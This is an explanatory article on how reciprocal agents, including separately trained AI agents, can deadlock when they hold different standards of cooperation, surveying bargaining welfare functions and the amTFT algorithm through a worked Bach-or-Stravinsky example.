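# Disagreement between reciprocal agents over what counts as cooperation

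## Reciprocal agents and the standard they judge partners by

A reciprocal agent, or conditional cooperator, cooperates while its partner does and withdraws cooperation when it detects defection. It can be a person, a firm, a state or a computer program. It judges its partner's conduct against a cooperative target, the joint behaviour that it counts as cooperation. The target is often obvious, but many situations offer several ways of cooperating that are better for both sides than a breakdown and that split the gains differently. Two reciprocal agents can then have different targets, and each will see the other as failing to cooperate. Game theorists have studied the choice among cooperative outcomes since the 1950s. More recently, machine learning researchers have studied it with a focus on software agents that different companies build separately and deploy to interact with one another.

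### Tit-for-tat and the labelled move

The usual model of reciprocity is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. In a common version, two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Defecting scores more in a single round whatever the partner does, yet two defectors score less than two cooperators. Repeating the game changes the incentives, because a player can respond to a defection in later rounds.

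In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for the repeated game and ran each program against all the others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. It also won a second tournament, whose entrants had all seen the results of the first. It has done less well since, finishing fourteenth out of fifty in the rerun most like the original, about twenty years later, but it is still the template for reciprocal agents.

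Tit-for-tat contains no theory of what cooperation is, and it doesn't need one in this game because the moves are labelled and both players read the labels the same way. Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, in the 2021 working draft *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, point out that most research on cooperation between learning agents has used games like this, with a single salient notion of cooperating. Even developers who never communicate can build agents that cooperate with each other in such a game.

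### A game with two ways to cooperate

Suppose two people want to go to a concert together. One prefers Bach (B), the other Stravinsky (S), and going alone is worth nothing to either. This game is called Bach or Stravinsky, and *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses an asymmetric version of it. Each cell lists player 1's payoff and then player 2's.

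| | Player 2 chooses B | Player 2 chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Neither move is labeled "cooperate". Suppose player 1 takes cooperation to mean the outcome with the largest total, which is B (5 points against 4), and player 2 takes it to mean the most equal outcome, which is S. Each does its part by its own definition, and both get nothing in this round and in every later round if they hold to their targets. Copying the partner's last move doesn't help, because two tit-for-tat players who start at different concerts swap places every round and never meet.

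The players can also fail to coordinate without being selfish. This happens if player 1 prefers equality and player 2 prefers large totals, because each then aims for the outcome that is worse for itself.

We can use this game to define most of the subject's vocabulary. An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Both going to B is an equilibrium, since player 2 would prefer that both go to S but would fall from 1 point to 0 by switching alone. Both going to S is another, for the same reason. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of outcomes in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. If both move from B to S, player 2 gains one point and player 1 loses two, so both outcomes are on the frontier. Taking turns is also on the frontier, with averages of 3 for player 1 and 1.5 for player 2. The *disagreement point* is what the players get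 if they fail to agree, which here is 0 each.

A game with several equilibria on the frontier, over which the parties have opposed preferences, is a *bargaining problem*. In pure coordination, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on, the parties only care about reaching the same solution. Lopsided payoffs also matter. In the symmetric version of the game, one concert gives the players 3 and 2 and the other gives them 2 and 3. They can toss a coin that both of them see, which maximises the total and gives each the same expected payoff, so it is hard to object to. In the asymmetric game, the same coin toss gives player 1 an expected payoff of 3 and player 2 an expected payoff of 1.5. A player who cares about equality can object to that, so the toss becomes another way of splitting the gains that the players can dispute.

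A *welfare function* is a rule that scores outcomes by both parties' payoffs. An agent's designer can use one to pick the cooperative target; adding up the payoffs selects B, while looking only at the worse-off party selects S. The designer usually acts for a *principal*, the person or organisation that trains an agent and deploys it to act on their behalf. Stastny and colleagues use *normative disagreement* for cases where principals have trained their agents on inconsistent but defensible welfare functions. They require a defensible function to be impartial, meaning that its score doesn't change when the two players trade places. This rules out some demands. For example, if the two equilibria had payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial function would select the second, and a player 2 who held out for it would just be greedy. In the game above, an impartial function could select either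 concert.

### What threats can sustain

Repeated play need not narrow the choice. According to the folk theorem, if the players are patient enough, almost any split that gives each of them more than it could secure alone can be an equilibrium of the repeated game. Both players follow an agreed schedule of moves, and if one departs from it, the other switches to whatever hurts the deviator most. Since a patient player cares about all the rounds to come, this threat outweighs a quick gain.

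The theorem rules out almost nothing of interest in the concert example. Player 1 can secure an average of 4/3 without any help by choosing B at random a third of the time, and player 2 can secure 2/3 by choosing B two thirds of the time. Both players do better than this under any schedule that has them meet every round, whether always at B, always at S, or at B on weekdays and S at weekends. Threats are barely needed to enforce such a schedule, because a player who deviates alone gets nothing in that round anyway. If the agents' targets clash and each insists on its own concert, both do worse than they could have done by randomising and ignoring their partner.

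Even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where one move is labelled "cooperate", reciprocal agents can disagree about how often a partner should cooperate. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) gives the example of an equilibrium in which one player cooperates all the time and the other only 70% of the time. With the payoffs above, the first averages 2.1 points and the second 3.6. Both do better than the 1 point they would get from mutual defection, so threats can sustain the arrangement. A tit-for-tat player who met the 70% cooperator would retaliate against the other 30%. According to the paper, strategies from different equilibria typically fail to cooperate with each other. This causes little trouble in practice in the Prisoner's Dilemma because the game is symmetric and the equal outcome stands out, but asymmetric games have no such obvious outcome.

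### Defection, error and a different standard

Suppose an agent expected its partner to go to B, but the partner went to S. The agent saw a single departure from its target, which could have at least three quite different causes.

The partner may have defected, meaning it gained at the other agent's expense while knowing what the arrangement required. Retaliation is the right response to defection because it removes the gain.

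The partner may also have made a mistake, in which case retaliation does harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when tit-for-tat players occasionally slip, one wrong move sets off a long run of alternating defections. Over a long game, the pair averages what two players choosing at random would get, which is 2.25 points a round in the version above, compared with 3 for steady cooperation. The standard remedy is to forgive some defections. With these payoffs, a well-known generous variant of tit-for-tat forgives a quarter of them.

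The remaining possibility is that the partner followed a different standard of cooperation, in which case neither retaliation nor forgiveness works. The partner has no gain from cheating for retaliation to remove, and if it judges by its own target, it will see retaliation as an unprovoked defection and may retaliate in turn. Forgiveness doesn't resolve the disagreement, because the partner will keep acting the same way in later rounds.

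Stastny and colleagues describe a norm as a set of compliant policies, a test for deviation, and a punishment for deviating. The test measures distance from the agent's own idea of compliance, so if that idea is mistaken or merely parochial, the agent can punish a partner that is cooperating. In one of their experiments, a grid game with coins, a reciprocal learning algorithm punished some of its partner's moves as defection, although those moves served an impartial welfare function.

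An agent that judges by results has a similar problem. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) examines learning methods that compare agents' raw rewards, and finds that in asymmetric games they can encourage an agent to punish a cooperative partner for earning more. It proposes placing each agent's behaviour within that agent's own range of possible rewards before comparing agents. In the concert example, this puts player 1 at the top of its range at B and halfway up at S, and player 2 the reverse. The complaint that player 1 earns four times as much at B then no longer applies. But the players still have to choose between B and S, and a partner who thinks absolute payoffs matter will reject the rescaling.

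Longer observation helps somewhat, because errors should look scattered while a rival standard should look consistent, including in rounds where following it lowers the partner's payoff. But in this game, a player 2 that sincerely cares about equality and one that only wants 2 points instead of 1 both go to S every time. To tell them apart, one would have to put the same agent in player 1's position, where equality and self-interest favor different concerts.

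### Agents that never trained together

Agents that learn together tend to settle these questions without anyone noticing. Researchers therefore distinguish *self-play*, which tests an agent with partners from its own training run, from *cross-play*, which tests it with partners from other runs. One run might settle on B and another on S. Each pair looks flawless in self-play, scoring 4 and 1 or 2 and 2, but players from different runs get nothing when paired. *ConventionPlay* (2026) uses cross-play to find out which conventions a population of agents has learned. It pairs every agent with every other and counts two as compatible if they score well together.

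The difficulty appears even when everyone wants the same thing. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two agents each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained in self-play scored the full point with their own training partners but failed entirely with agents from other runs, because each run had arbitrarily settled on one of the nine identical levers. Agents trained to avoid arbitrary choices all chose the 0.9 lever. This works because that lever is the only distinctive one and both players give up the same tenth of a point. In the concert game both options are distinctive, B for its total and S for its equality.

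*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reports an experiment with two copies of GPT-3.5, an older language model. One had been trained to pull right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and the other to pull left, as in India. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while copies without this training failed in 2 of 40. Nobody gained from the failures, and a short exchange of messages would presumably have prevented most of them.

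When agents have different principals, their interests diverge too, and the closest analogy is a house sale in Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). A house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. Saying so won't persuade the seller, who knows how much the buyer values the house. So the buyer commits himself. He might bet a third party $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000, or send an agent whose board of directors has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. The seller must now accept $16,000 or lose the sale, and he accepts. But the seller could have committed himself first, at $19,000. Schelling then has the two bargain by letter, under an oath that binds each man when he signs but reaches the other only later. If both sign before either letter arrives, there is no sale, because each has bound himself to a price the other can no longer accept,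 even though both would have preferred a sale at either price.

The 2021 working draft by Stastny and colleagues compares the developers of machine learning systems to these bargainers. Training fixes how an agent trades off its principal's interests against everyone else's, and after deployment the agent follows that trade-off as the buyer's agent follows the board's instructions. The comparison arguably gives developers too much credit. Schelling's buyer commits himself on purpose and makes sure the seller knows, because a commitment wins concessions only if the other side can see it. A developer may build in a trade-off without thinking of it as a bargaining position, and the other side may be unable to detect it, in which case the agent risks deadlock without gaining any leverage.

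An outsider can't easily impose a common standard either. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that requiring all agents to use the same learning algorithm, or changing their objectives, is unlikely to help when self-interested parties develop the agents independently. Letting the agents talk is more promising, but it helps less here than it would for the drivers. In pure coordination, an agent can safely announce that it will accept any solution, because every solution suits it equally well. In a bargaining problem, according to the working draft, a partner that insists on its own favourite can exploit an agent that is open to every efficient outcome.

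## What theory says about which cooperative outcome to choose

If an agent that accepts any efficient outcome is easy to exploit, its designer has a reason to choose one cooperative target before deployment. Two designers working independently then need to choose the same target. This is easy in some games, and bargaining theory explains which ones.

### Symmetric and asymmetric bargaining

Stastny and colleagues divide games with several equilibria on the Pareto frontier into pure coordination games and bargaining problems. In pure coordination games, players need a convention but no welfare function. Bargaining problems are either symmetric or asymmetric. A game is symmetric if, whenever the players can reach payoffs of (a, b), they can also reach (b, a).

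The temptation to cheat is separate from the asymmetric bargaining problem. The Prisoner's Dilemma has only the temptation, the asymmetric concert game has only the bargaining problem, and other games have both.

In the symmetric concert game, with payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), the players' roles are interchangeable. This gives them a focal point, Schelling's term for a solution that stands out, so that each player expects the other to expect it. Every finite symmetric game has an equilibrium in which both players behave alike, but it can be a poor one. In this game, if the players share no signal, that equilibrium has each going to their own favourite concert three fifths of the time. They meet on fewer than half the nights and average 1.2 points each, less than the 2 points a player gets by joining the other at the other's favourite. If they choose the concert by tossing a coin that both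 can see, they average 2.5 points each. Taking turns gives the same average, once they have settled who goes first.

The coin is also a choice that designers who have never met can settle on, because none of the standard welfare functions ranks anything above it. An impartial function gives (3, 2) and (2, 3) the same score. Tossing a fair coin between them gives each player 2.5 on average, which scores at least as high unless the function rewards inequality. Stastny and colleagues write that every impartial function recommends the fair coin, which is slightly too strong. The sum of the squared payoffs is impartial, but it is higher for either concert (13) than for the coin (12.5). The plain sum is 5 in all three cases, so by that measure the coin is no better or worse than either concert.

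Impartiality is less useful for choosing an outcome in an asymmetric game. It lets a designer swap the payoffs in one outcome and check whether another outcome is then better for both players. This rules out the greedy demand for (1, 11) over (15, 10), because swapping (1, 11) gives (11, 1), which is worse than (15, 10) for both. In the asymmetric concert game, swapping (4, 1) gives (1, 4), which is better than (2, 2) for one player and worse for the other, so impartiality doesn't rank the two outcomes. There is also no single focal point, since the coin and both concerts are now all possible focal points.

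### Four welfare functions

Bargaining theory has four main candidates for the missing rule. The table follows *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008). V1 and V2 are the players' average payoffs, and d1 and d2 are their payoffs at the disagreement point. The best hopes, a1 and a2, are the most each player could get without pushing the other below their disagreement payoff.

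| Welfare function | What it maximises | Choice in the asymmetric concert game |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | V1 + V2 | always B: (4, 1) |
| Egalitarian | the smaller of V1 − d1 and V2 − d2 | always S: (2, 2) |
| Nash | (V1 − d1) × (V2 − d2) | B half the time: (3, 1.5) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | the smaller of (V1 − d1)/(a1 − d1) and (V2 − d2)/(a2 − d2) | B half the time: (3, 1.5) |

To check these, suppose the players meet at B in a fraction p of the rounds and at S in the rest. Player 1 then averages 2 + 2p and player 2 averages 2 − p.

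- The sum is 4 + p, which is largest when they always choose B.
- Player 2 never has more than player 1, so the egalitarian rule maximises 2 − p, and they always choose S.
- The product is 4 + 2p − 2p². It equals 4 at either concert and peaks at 4.5 when p is one half.
- The best hopes are 4 and 2, and at p = 1/2 each player gets three quarters of its own.

The last two results depend on the players being able to toss a coin or take turns. If they could do neither, the two concerts would tie under both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rules. Nash assumes in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) that bargainers can always agree to randomise.

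The egalitarian result depends on the payoffs the players receive if they fail to agree. The table sets these to zero. If they are instead the 4/3 and 2/3 that the players can secure by randomising alone, equalising the gains means choosing B in two rounds out of nine, for payoffs of about (2.44, 1.78). The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky choices do not change in this game.

Equality can also mean equal losses. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) discusses a rule under which each player's payoff is the same amount below the best they could hope for. In the concert game this means B two thirds of the time, for payoffs of about (3.33, 1.33). Two principals who both believe in equality could therefore deploy agents with quite different targets.

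### Weights and units

A designer who thinks the plain sum treats player 2 badly might give player 2's payoff a fixed weight w. The weighted sum is then 2 + 2w + (2 − w)p, which is largest when the players always choose B if w is below 2, and when they always choose S if w is above 2. At exactly 2, every mixture ties with a score of 6. No weight makes an intermediate mixture the unique best choice, because the frontier between the two concerts is a straight line.

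This makes near-agreement worthless. If one principal sets w at 1.9 and the other at 2.1, their agents go to different concerts every night.

The Nash product does better in this respect. Kıbrıs describes a weighted version for players with unequal bargaining power, in which each player's gain is raised to an exponent. If player 1's exponent is q and player 2's is 1 − q, the solution in the concert game is to choose B in a share p = 3q − 1 of rounds, for any q between one third and two thirds. If one principal sets q at 0.50 and the other at 0.52, their solutions choose B in 50% and 56% of rounds. If both agents consult the same public random number each night, they go to different concerts only 6% of the time.

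If the weights stay equal but all of player 2's payoffs are multiplied by three, the concerts are worth (4, 3) and (2, 6). S now has the larger total, 8 against 7, so the utilitarian choice switches from B to S. The egalitarian choice moves the other way, from always S to B four times out of five, which gives each player 3.6 on average. Under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules, the players still choose B half the time.

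Tripling player 2's payoffs does not change its preferences. Nash uses John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's notion of utility, in which the numbers record only how a person ranks outcomes and gambles over outcomes. Before the tripling, player 2 was indifferent between a certain 1 at B and a coin toss between 2 and nothing. Now it is indifferent between a certain 3 and a coin toss between 6 and nothing, which is the same choice between the same concerts. Tripling a learning agent's reward likewise leaves its best policy unchanged.

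"Maximise joint welfare" therefore has no definite meaning until someone decides how many units of player 1's payoff one unit of player 2's is worth. Tripling player 2's payoffs has the same effect as setting w, the weight on player 2's payoff, to 3. A developer who adds up two agents' rewards has chosen a weight, perhaps without noticing. The egalitarian rule also requires deciding how the two players' payoffs compare.

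Calling the concert game "asymmetric" also relies on comparing the two players' payoffs. If we double player 2's payoffs, the concerts are worth (4, 2) and (2, 4), and the game is symmetric. Nash counts a bargaining problem as symmetric if some choice of units makes it so, and the concert game meets that definition. In the doubled units, tossing a coin between the concerts gives (3, 3), which is the egalitarian choice, maximises the product and ties for the largest sum. According to Rachmilevitch, any two-player problem whose frontier has no straight stretches can be rescaled so that the egalitarian, product-maximising and sum-maximising solutions coincide. A utilitarian and an egalitarian principal may therefore be disagreeing, at least in part, about which units to use.

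Money sometimes provides a common unit for comparing payoffs. Suppose the payoffs are dollars, a dollar matters equally to both players, and they can pay each other. They can then choose B, which yields 5 dollars in total, and split the money equally by having player 1 pay player 2 1.50 dollars. All four rules allow this, although the utilitarian rule would also allow any other split. Nash finds that in the general case each bargainer gets the same money profit. Many of the payoffs that principals care about have no common unit that can be transferred like this.

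If payoffs are private, players can also gain by misreporting them. Player 2 gains by exaggerating its payoffs under the utilitarian rule, and player 1 gains by understating its payoffs under the egalitarian rule. If player 1 reports a third of its true payoffs, the egalitarian target changes from S in every round to B in four rounds out of five. Scale-free rules, whose choice doesn't depend on the units, remove this incentive.

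The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen ways to split a cake* discusses the textbook view that the Nash solution involves no comparison of utilities between people. The solution still depends on each person's attitude to risk. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a candidate country bargain over a tariff t between 0 and 1. The candidate's payoff is t and the Union's is 1 − t, and the Nash solution is a tariff of one half. If the candidate becomes more risk-averse, so that its payoff is the square root of t, the tariff falls to one third. The more risk-averse candidate therefore does better by pretending to be less risk-averse than it is.

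### The case for each rule

Theorists usually defend a rule by listing conditions that a good rule should meet and proving that only that rule meets them all. The four rules treat the players symmetrically and choose efficient outcomes, except that in some games the egalitarian rule misses a gain one player could have had without hurting the other. The rules differ on the following conditions, as Kıbrıs sets them out.

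| Condition | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A change of units doesn't affect the choice | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Removing outcomes that the rule didn't choose doesn't affect the choice | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A player never loses when the options expand and the other's best hope stays the same | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nobody ever loses when the options expand | No | Yes | No | No |

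**Utilitarian.** In *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk say that Mill, Sidgwick and Hare argued for utilitarianism but took adding up people's welfare for granted. They credit the economist John Harsanyi with finally giving compelling arguments for it. In one of these arguments, you choose an outcome knowing that you have an equal chance of being either player. You would choose B because you could expect 2.5 points there and only 2 at S.

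His other argument assumes that society's preferences should meet the same standards of rationality as an individual's, and that society should be indifferent whenever everyone in it is. It follows that society ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities. The Nash product violates the rationality requirement in the concert game. The product is 4 for either concert but 4.5 for a coin toss between them, whereas a rational individual who is indifferent between two outcomes is also indifferent to a toss between them. A defender of the product can reply that a fair chance is worth something to the player who would otherwise lose out. His argument also leaves the weights open, and in this game they determine which concert ranks higher.

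*Step-by-step negotiations and utilitarianism* gives a separate defence of the utilitarian rule, based on how people negotiate. It derives the rule, restricted to outcomes that leave nobody below the disagreement point, from several classical conditions and a new one about bargaining in stages. One classical condition requires the parties to choose an efficient outcome if some outcome gives everyone their best hope at once. If a weak general efficiency requirement replaces that condition, the egalitarian rule is the only other rule allowed. The restriction matters because the plain sum ignores the disagreement point. If player 2 could have an evening at home worth 1.2, maximising the plain sum would still mean sending player 2 to B for 1.

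Kıbrıs attributes the main result on the **egalitarian** rule to the economist Ehud Kalai, who showed in 1977 that it is the only symmetric and weakly efficient rule under which expanding the options never hurts a player and shifting a player's zero point makes no difference. The condition about expansion matters for reciprocal agents because either can withhold cooperation. Suppose player 2 comes to enjoy Stravinsky twice as much, so that S is worth (2, 4). The utilitarian choice moves to S, and player 1 drops from 4 points to 2. Player 1 would therefore have done better to prevent the improvement in its partner's prospects. Under the egalitarian rule, both players rise from 2 points to 2.8.

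Choosing an outcome because it makes two numbers equal requires comparing their units, and a principal who thinks such comparisons are meaningless has no reason to care about the equality.

Nash asked how much each bargainer should expect to get if both are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's tastes. His proof can be applied to the concert game by doubling player 2's payoffs, which should not affect which outcome is chosen. The game is then symmetric, so the players should do equally well, and the best equal outcome is (3, 3). In the original payoffs, this is (3, 1.5).

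If rescaling the players' utilities can make a game symmetric, every efficient, symmetric and scale-free rule must choose the same outcome, so the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules agree. For other games, Nash adds the condition that removing unchosen outcomes must not change the choice. He argues that if two people would agree that some outcome is fair, they should also be willing to agree not to consider certain others, and that this should not change the bargain they reach.

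Kıbrıs also reports strategic support for the Nash solution. If two players take turns making offers, their agreement approaches it as they become more patient. In a game that Eric van Damme proposed in 1986, each player names a bargaining rule. If the two rules conflict, the players discard the outcomes that give either of them more than its own rule did, apply both rules to what remains, and repeat. For a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both players to name the Nash rule. This procedure wouldn't help a utilitarian player 1 and an egalitarian player 2 in the concert game, because each player's rule already gives it the most it could possibly get, leaving no outcomes to discard.

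These results describe what hard bargainers would end up with, but a principal might want something fairer. Rachmilevitch gives scale-freeness a moral interpretation. When you divide a pie under a scale-free rule, your share doesn't depend on how intensely the other person wants theirs, so you can't take advantage of a partner with a low willingness to pay. He also reports that, for two players, the Nash rule is the only continuous scale-free rule that always gives each player at least the smaller of their utilitarian and egalitarian payoffs. That makes it a natural compromise between the principals who disagree in the concert game.

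**Kalai-Smorodinsky.** This rule arose from the objection that the Nash rule can give a player less when an outcome becomes better for that player. Suppose player 2 comes to like Bach slightly more, so that B is worth (4, 1.4) and nothing else changes. The product is now largest when the players always choose B, so player 2 gets 1.4, down from 1.5. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces Nash's condition about removed outcomes with one that prevents this, and proves that only one rule satisfies the new list of conditions. That rule gives (3.25, 1.625) here, so both players gain from the change.

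The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule can still leave one player worse off when the other's payoff rises. If player 1's payoff at B rises from 4 to 6, the most player 1 can hope to get also rises, and the rule cuts player 2's payoff from 1.5 to about 1.43. The Nash rule cuts it to 1.25. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule meets only the weaker condition in the table, although Stastny and colleagues list it as a rule under which no increase in payoffs makes anybody worse off.

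Critics of the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule also dislike its reliance on best hopes. Suppose the orchestra plays Stravinsky on at most half the nights. The Nash rule still selects the even mixture, which remains available. But Player 2's best hope falls from 2 to 1.5, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule moves to B on five nights out of seven. Whether this is a flaw depends on whether options that nobody would have chosen can strengthen a claim. People often reason as if they can, for instance when they measure a concession from the best deal they might have had. According to Rachmilevitch, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is the only scale-free rule for two players that always gives each at least the smaller of their equal-gain and equal-loss payoffs.

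A principal who cannot compare the players' payoffs has good reason to prefer the two unit-free answers, which coincide at (3, 1.5) in the concert game, to the two that compare units. If the principals can compare payoffs, that reason no longer applies, because ignoring the units throws away information about who gains how much. The theorems don't determine which case applies. According to the working draft by Stastny and colleagues, experiments on which rule people prefer are inconclusive.

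### Sharing a welfare function without sharing a policy

Even if both principals adopt the Nash product, their agents can still fail to coordinate every night, because a welfare function scores outcomes and an agent needs a policy. If one agent alternates starting with B and the other alternates starting with S, they choose differently every time. The Nash product can't break the tie between the two orders, even if early rounds count for more. It equals 4 + 2p − 2p², where p is B's share of the total weight, and this is symmetric around one half. Starting with B puts p a little over one half and starting with S puts it equally far under, so both orders score the same.

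Agents can follow strategies from different equilibria even if each equilibrium is optimal by the same standard. This is called the *equilibrium selection problem*. The utilitarian and egalitarian rules reduce the problem here because each selects a single concert, so the agents have no schedule to agree on. But two agents that agree on the concert can still respond differently to a missed night. If one withdraws for one round and the other for ten, a single missed night can leave one cooperating while the other is still withdrawn.

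The working draft suggests that in small games principals could quite easily coordinate on a welfare function and on one of the equilibria that maximise it, but that full coordination is likely to be intractable in more complex systems. It calls for methods that capture most of the benefit with little communication between principals.

Agents that use the same standard can also fail to coordinate because their beliefs differ. Suppose both agents maximise the expected total, and a soloist may appear at the Stravinsky concert, which would make the concert worth 4 to player 2 instead of 2. Player 1's agent puts the chance at 40%, so it expects a total of 4.8 at S and goes to B, where the total is 5. Player 2's agent puts the chance at 60%, so it expects a total of 5.2 at S and goes there. Both players get nothing because their agents chose different concerts.

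Evidence about soloists would eventually bring the two estimates together, but beliefs about the other agent's private information are harder to correct. Standard game theory assumes a common prior, meaning that the players start from the same probabilities and each knows that the other does. Agents from different developers may not share one, and choosing one for them is called the *prior selection problem*. Stastny and colleagues similarly note that in games with private information, it is not settled what a reasonable agent should believe, and that the resulting disagreements are not always about welfare functions.

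A commitment shows how harmful this can be. Suppose player 1 announces that it will play B whatever player 2 does. It may have bound itself, or it may be bluffing and ready to follow player 2 to S. If player 2 gives in, it gets 1 for certain. If it holds out, it gets 2 against a bluffer and 0 against a committed player, so it should give in only if it thinks the commitment is more likely than not to be real. Player 1 should bind itself only if it expects player 2 to give in.

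With a common prior, if the shared probability is below one half, player 1 knows that player 2 will hold out, so it doesn't commit. Now suppose player 2 puts the probability at 30%, but player 1 thinks player 2 puts it at 70%. Player 1 commits, player 2 holds out, and both get nothing, although each acted sensibly on its own beliefs. Averaging the probabilities the agents report would not reliably help, because player 2 gains by claiming to be doubtful and player 1 gains by claiming to be resolved.

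## How a reciprocal algorithm treats a partner with another standard

Principals may deploy their agents without ever agreeing on a standard. Each agent must then judge whether a partner with an unknown target is cooperating, and much depends on how it measures defection. The main example is approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), which Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) introduced in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*. They designed it for video games and other settings where moves are not labelled as cooperation or defection. The algorithm is old for the field, but Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) adopt a simplified version of its central switching rule in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*.

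### Tit-for-tat without labelled moves

In a game that runs over many steps, a single move such as walking left is neither cooperation nor defection, so the agent has to learn what cooperation and defection look like before it can reciprocate. Its developer can train it on the game in advance, but it then plays only once, with an unknown partner. Building the agent takes four steps.

1. The developer trains two copies of the agent together and rewards each with the sum of both players' rewards. This produces a cooperative policy for each player.
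2. The developer trains another two copies, rewarding each only with its own reward. This produces a selfish policy, which will serve as the punishment.
3. During play, the agent compares the partner's actual move with the one that the cooperative policy prescribes. The difference in what the partner can expect to earn is the *debit*.
4. The agent keeps a running total of the debits and cooperates while the total is below a threshold. Once the total passes the threshold, the agent plays the selfish policy for k rounds and then goes back to cooperating.

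The debit for one move is

d = Q₂(actual move) − Q₂(prescribed move),

where Q₂ is the partner's expected reward if it makes that move now and both players cooperate from then on. The agent can learn these values in training or estimate them by simulating the rest of the game. Either way, it needs to know the partner's rewards. It chooses k so that the punishment costs the partner more than α times the debit, where α is a number above 1.

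In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a partner who defects against a cooperator gets 5 instead of 3, so the debit is 2. Each round of mutual defection then lowers the partner's payoff by 2, from 3 to 1. If α is 1.5, the partner's total loss has to exceed 3, so two rounds of punishment are enough.

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that even a partner who knows everything about the agent does best by cooperating whenever the agent does. The proof assumes that, after discounting, the partner would lose more if cooperation ended for good than it could gain from any single deviation. Two agents of this kind that start out cooperating and make no errors will cooperate forever.

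The debit measures the partner's gain, so harmless differences in behaviour don't count against the partner. In the paper's Coin Game, two players on a grid collect coloured coins. A player gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but loses 2 when the other player takes a coin of its colour. If the partner reaches its own coin by an unexpected route of the same length, it has gained nothing extra and its debit is zero. If it takes the other player's coin, it gains a point that it would have forgone under the cooperative policy.

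### The assumption of a single way to cooperate

Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that cooperative policies are exchangeable. This means that if two pairs of policies both maximise the total payoff, one player's policy from the first pair also maximises it when combined with the other player's policy from the second. They also assume that every such pair divides the total in the same way. They write that if either assumption fails, the players have a coordination problem as well as a cooperation problem, and they leave a full solution to the coordination problem outside the paper's scope.

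The symmetric concert game, with payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), violates both assumptions. The players get the maximum total of 5 if both always choose B or both always choose S, but they get nothing if each follows a different plan. The two plans also favour different players.

The asymmetric game satisfies these assumptions. Only one plan reaches a total of 5, with both players choosing B every time, so two agents trained on the summed reward would have nothing to disagree about. The assumptions cover different ways of maximising one objective, but not a partner whose developer chose another objective.

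Lerer and Peysakhovich treat the sum of rewards as a choice. They call it natural for the symmetric games they study, but note that people also care about inequality and social norms, and that other applications would need a different focal point. The developer would then change the training objective and keep the rest of the algorithm. Stastny and colleagues do this in amTFT(w), where w can be any welfare function. They also replace the selfish policy with one that minimises the partner's reward. This makes sense in the concert game, because selfish training could easily lead both players to attend the same concert, which would not punish the partner.

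Changing the objective helps only if the partner's developer adopts the same one. Other reciprocal learners avoid the issue because they are limited to symmetric games. For example, *Foolproof Cooperative Learning* (Jacq, Perolat and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that converges to tit-for-tat behaviour, and proves that the algorithm is an equilibrium among learning algorithms in repeated symmetric games.

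### Deadlock without punishment

When a utilitarian player 1 meets an egalitarian player 2 in the asymmetric concert game, each using amTFT with its own welfare function, player 1 goes to B and player 2 goes to S. Each then calculates what its partner gained by not joining it.

| | Player 1's calculation | Player 2's calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Move expected from the partner | B | S |
| Partner's payoff if it had made that move | 1 | 2 |
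| Partner's actual payoff | 0 | 0 |
| Debit | −1 | −2 |

Both debits are negative because each partner hurt itself by deviating, so neither agent punishes. Both keep following their cooperative policies and get nothing in every round. If the players swap standards, they still fail to coordinate, but the mismatch is reversed and the debits are −2 and −4. In the working draft by Stastny and colleagues, agents trained on such clashing standards also averaged zero, regardless of which player held which standard.

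The running total makes the misreading slightly worse, because the published formula adds each round's figure to the balance even when it is negative. After ten missed concerts, player 2's balance with player 1 is −10. Player 2 has built up credit for being stubborn, and in a game that also offered chances to cheat, it could use that credit to cheat for a while without punishment.

Stastny and colleagues don't think the absence of punishment is necessarily bad, since they hold that an agent should treat normative disagreement differently from defection. They object that amTFT has no other response. Punishment would achieve nothing here anyway, because the harshest thing player 1 can do to a partner at S is stay at B, where it already is.

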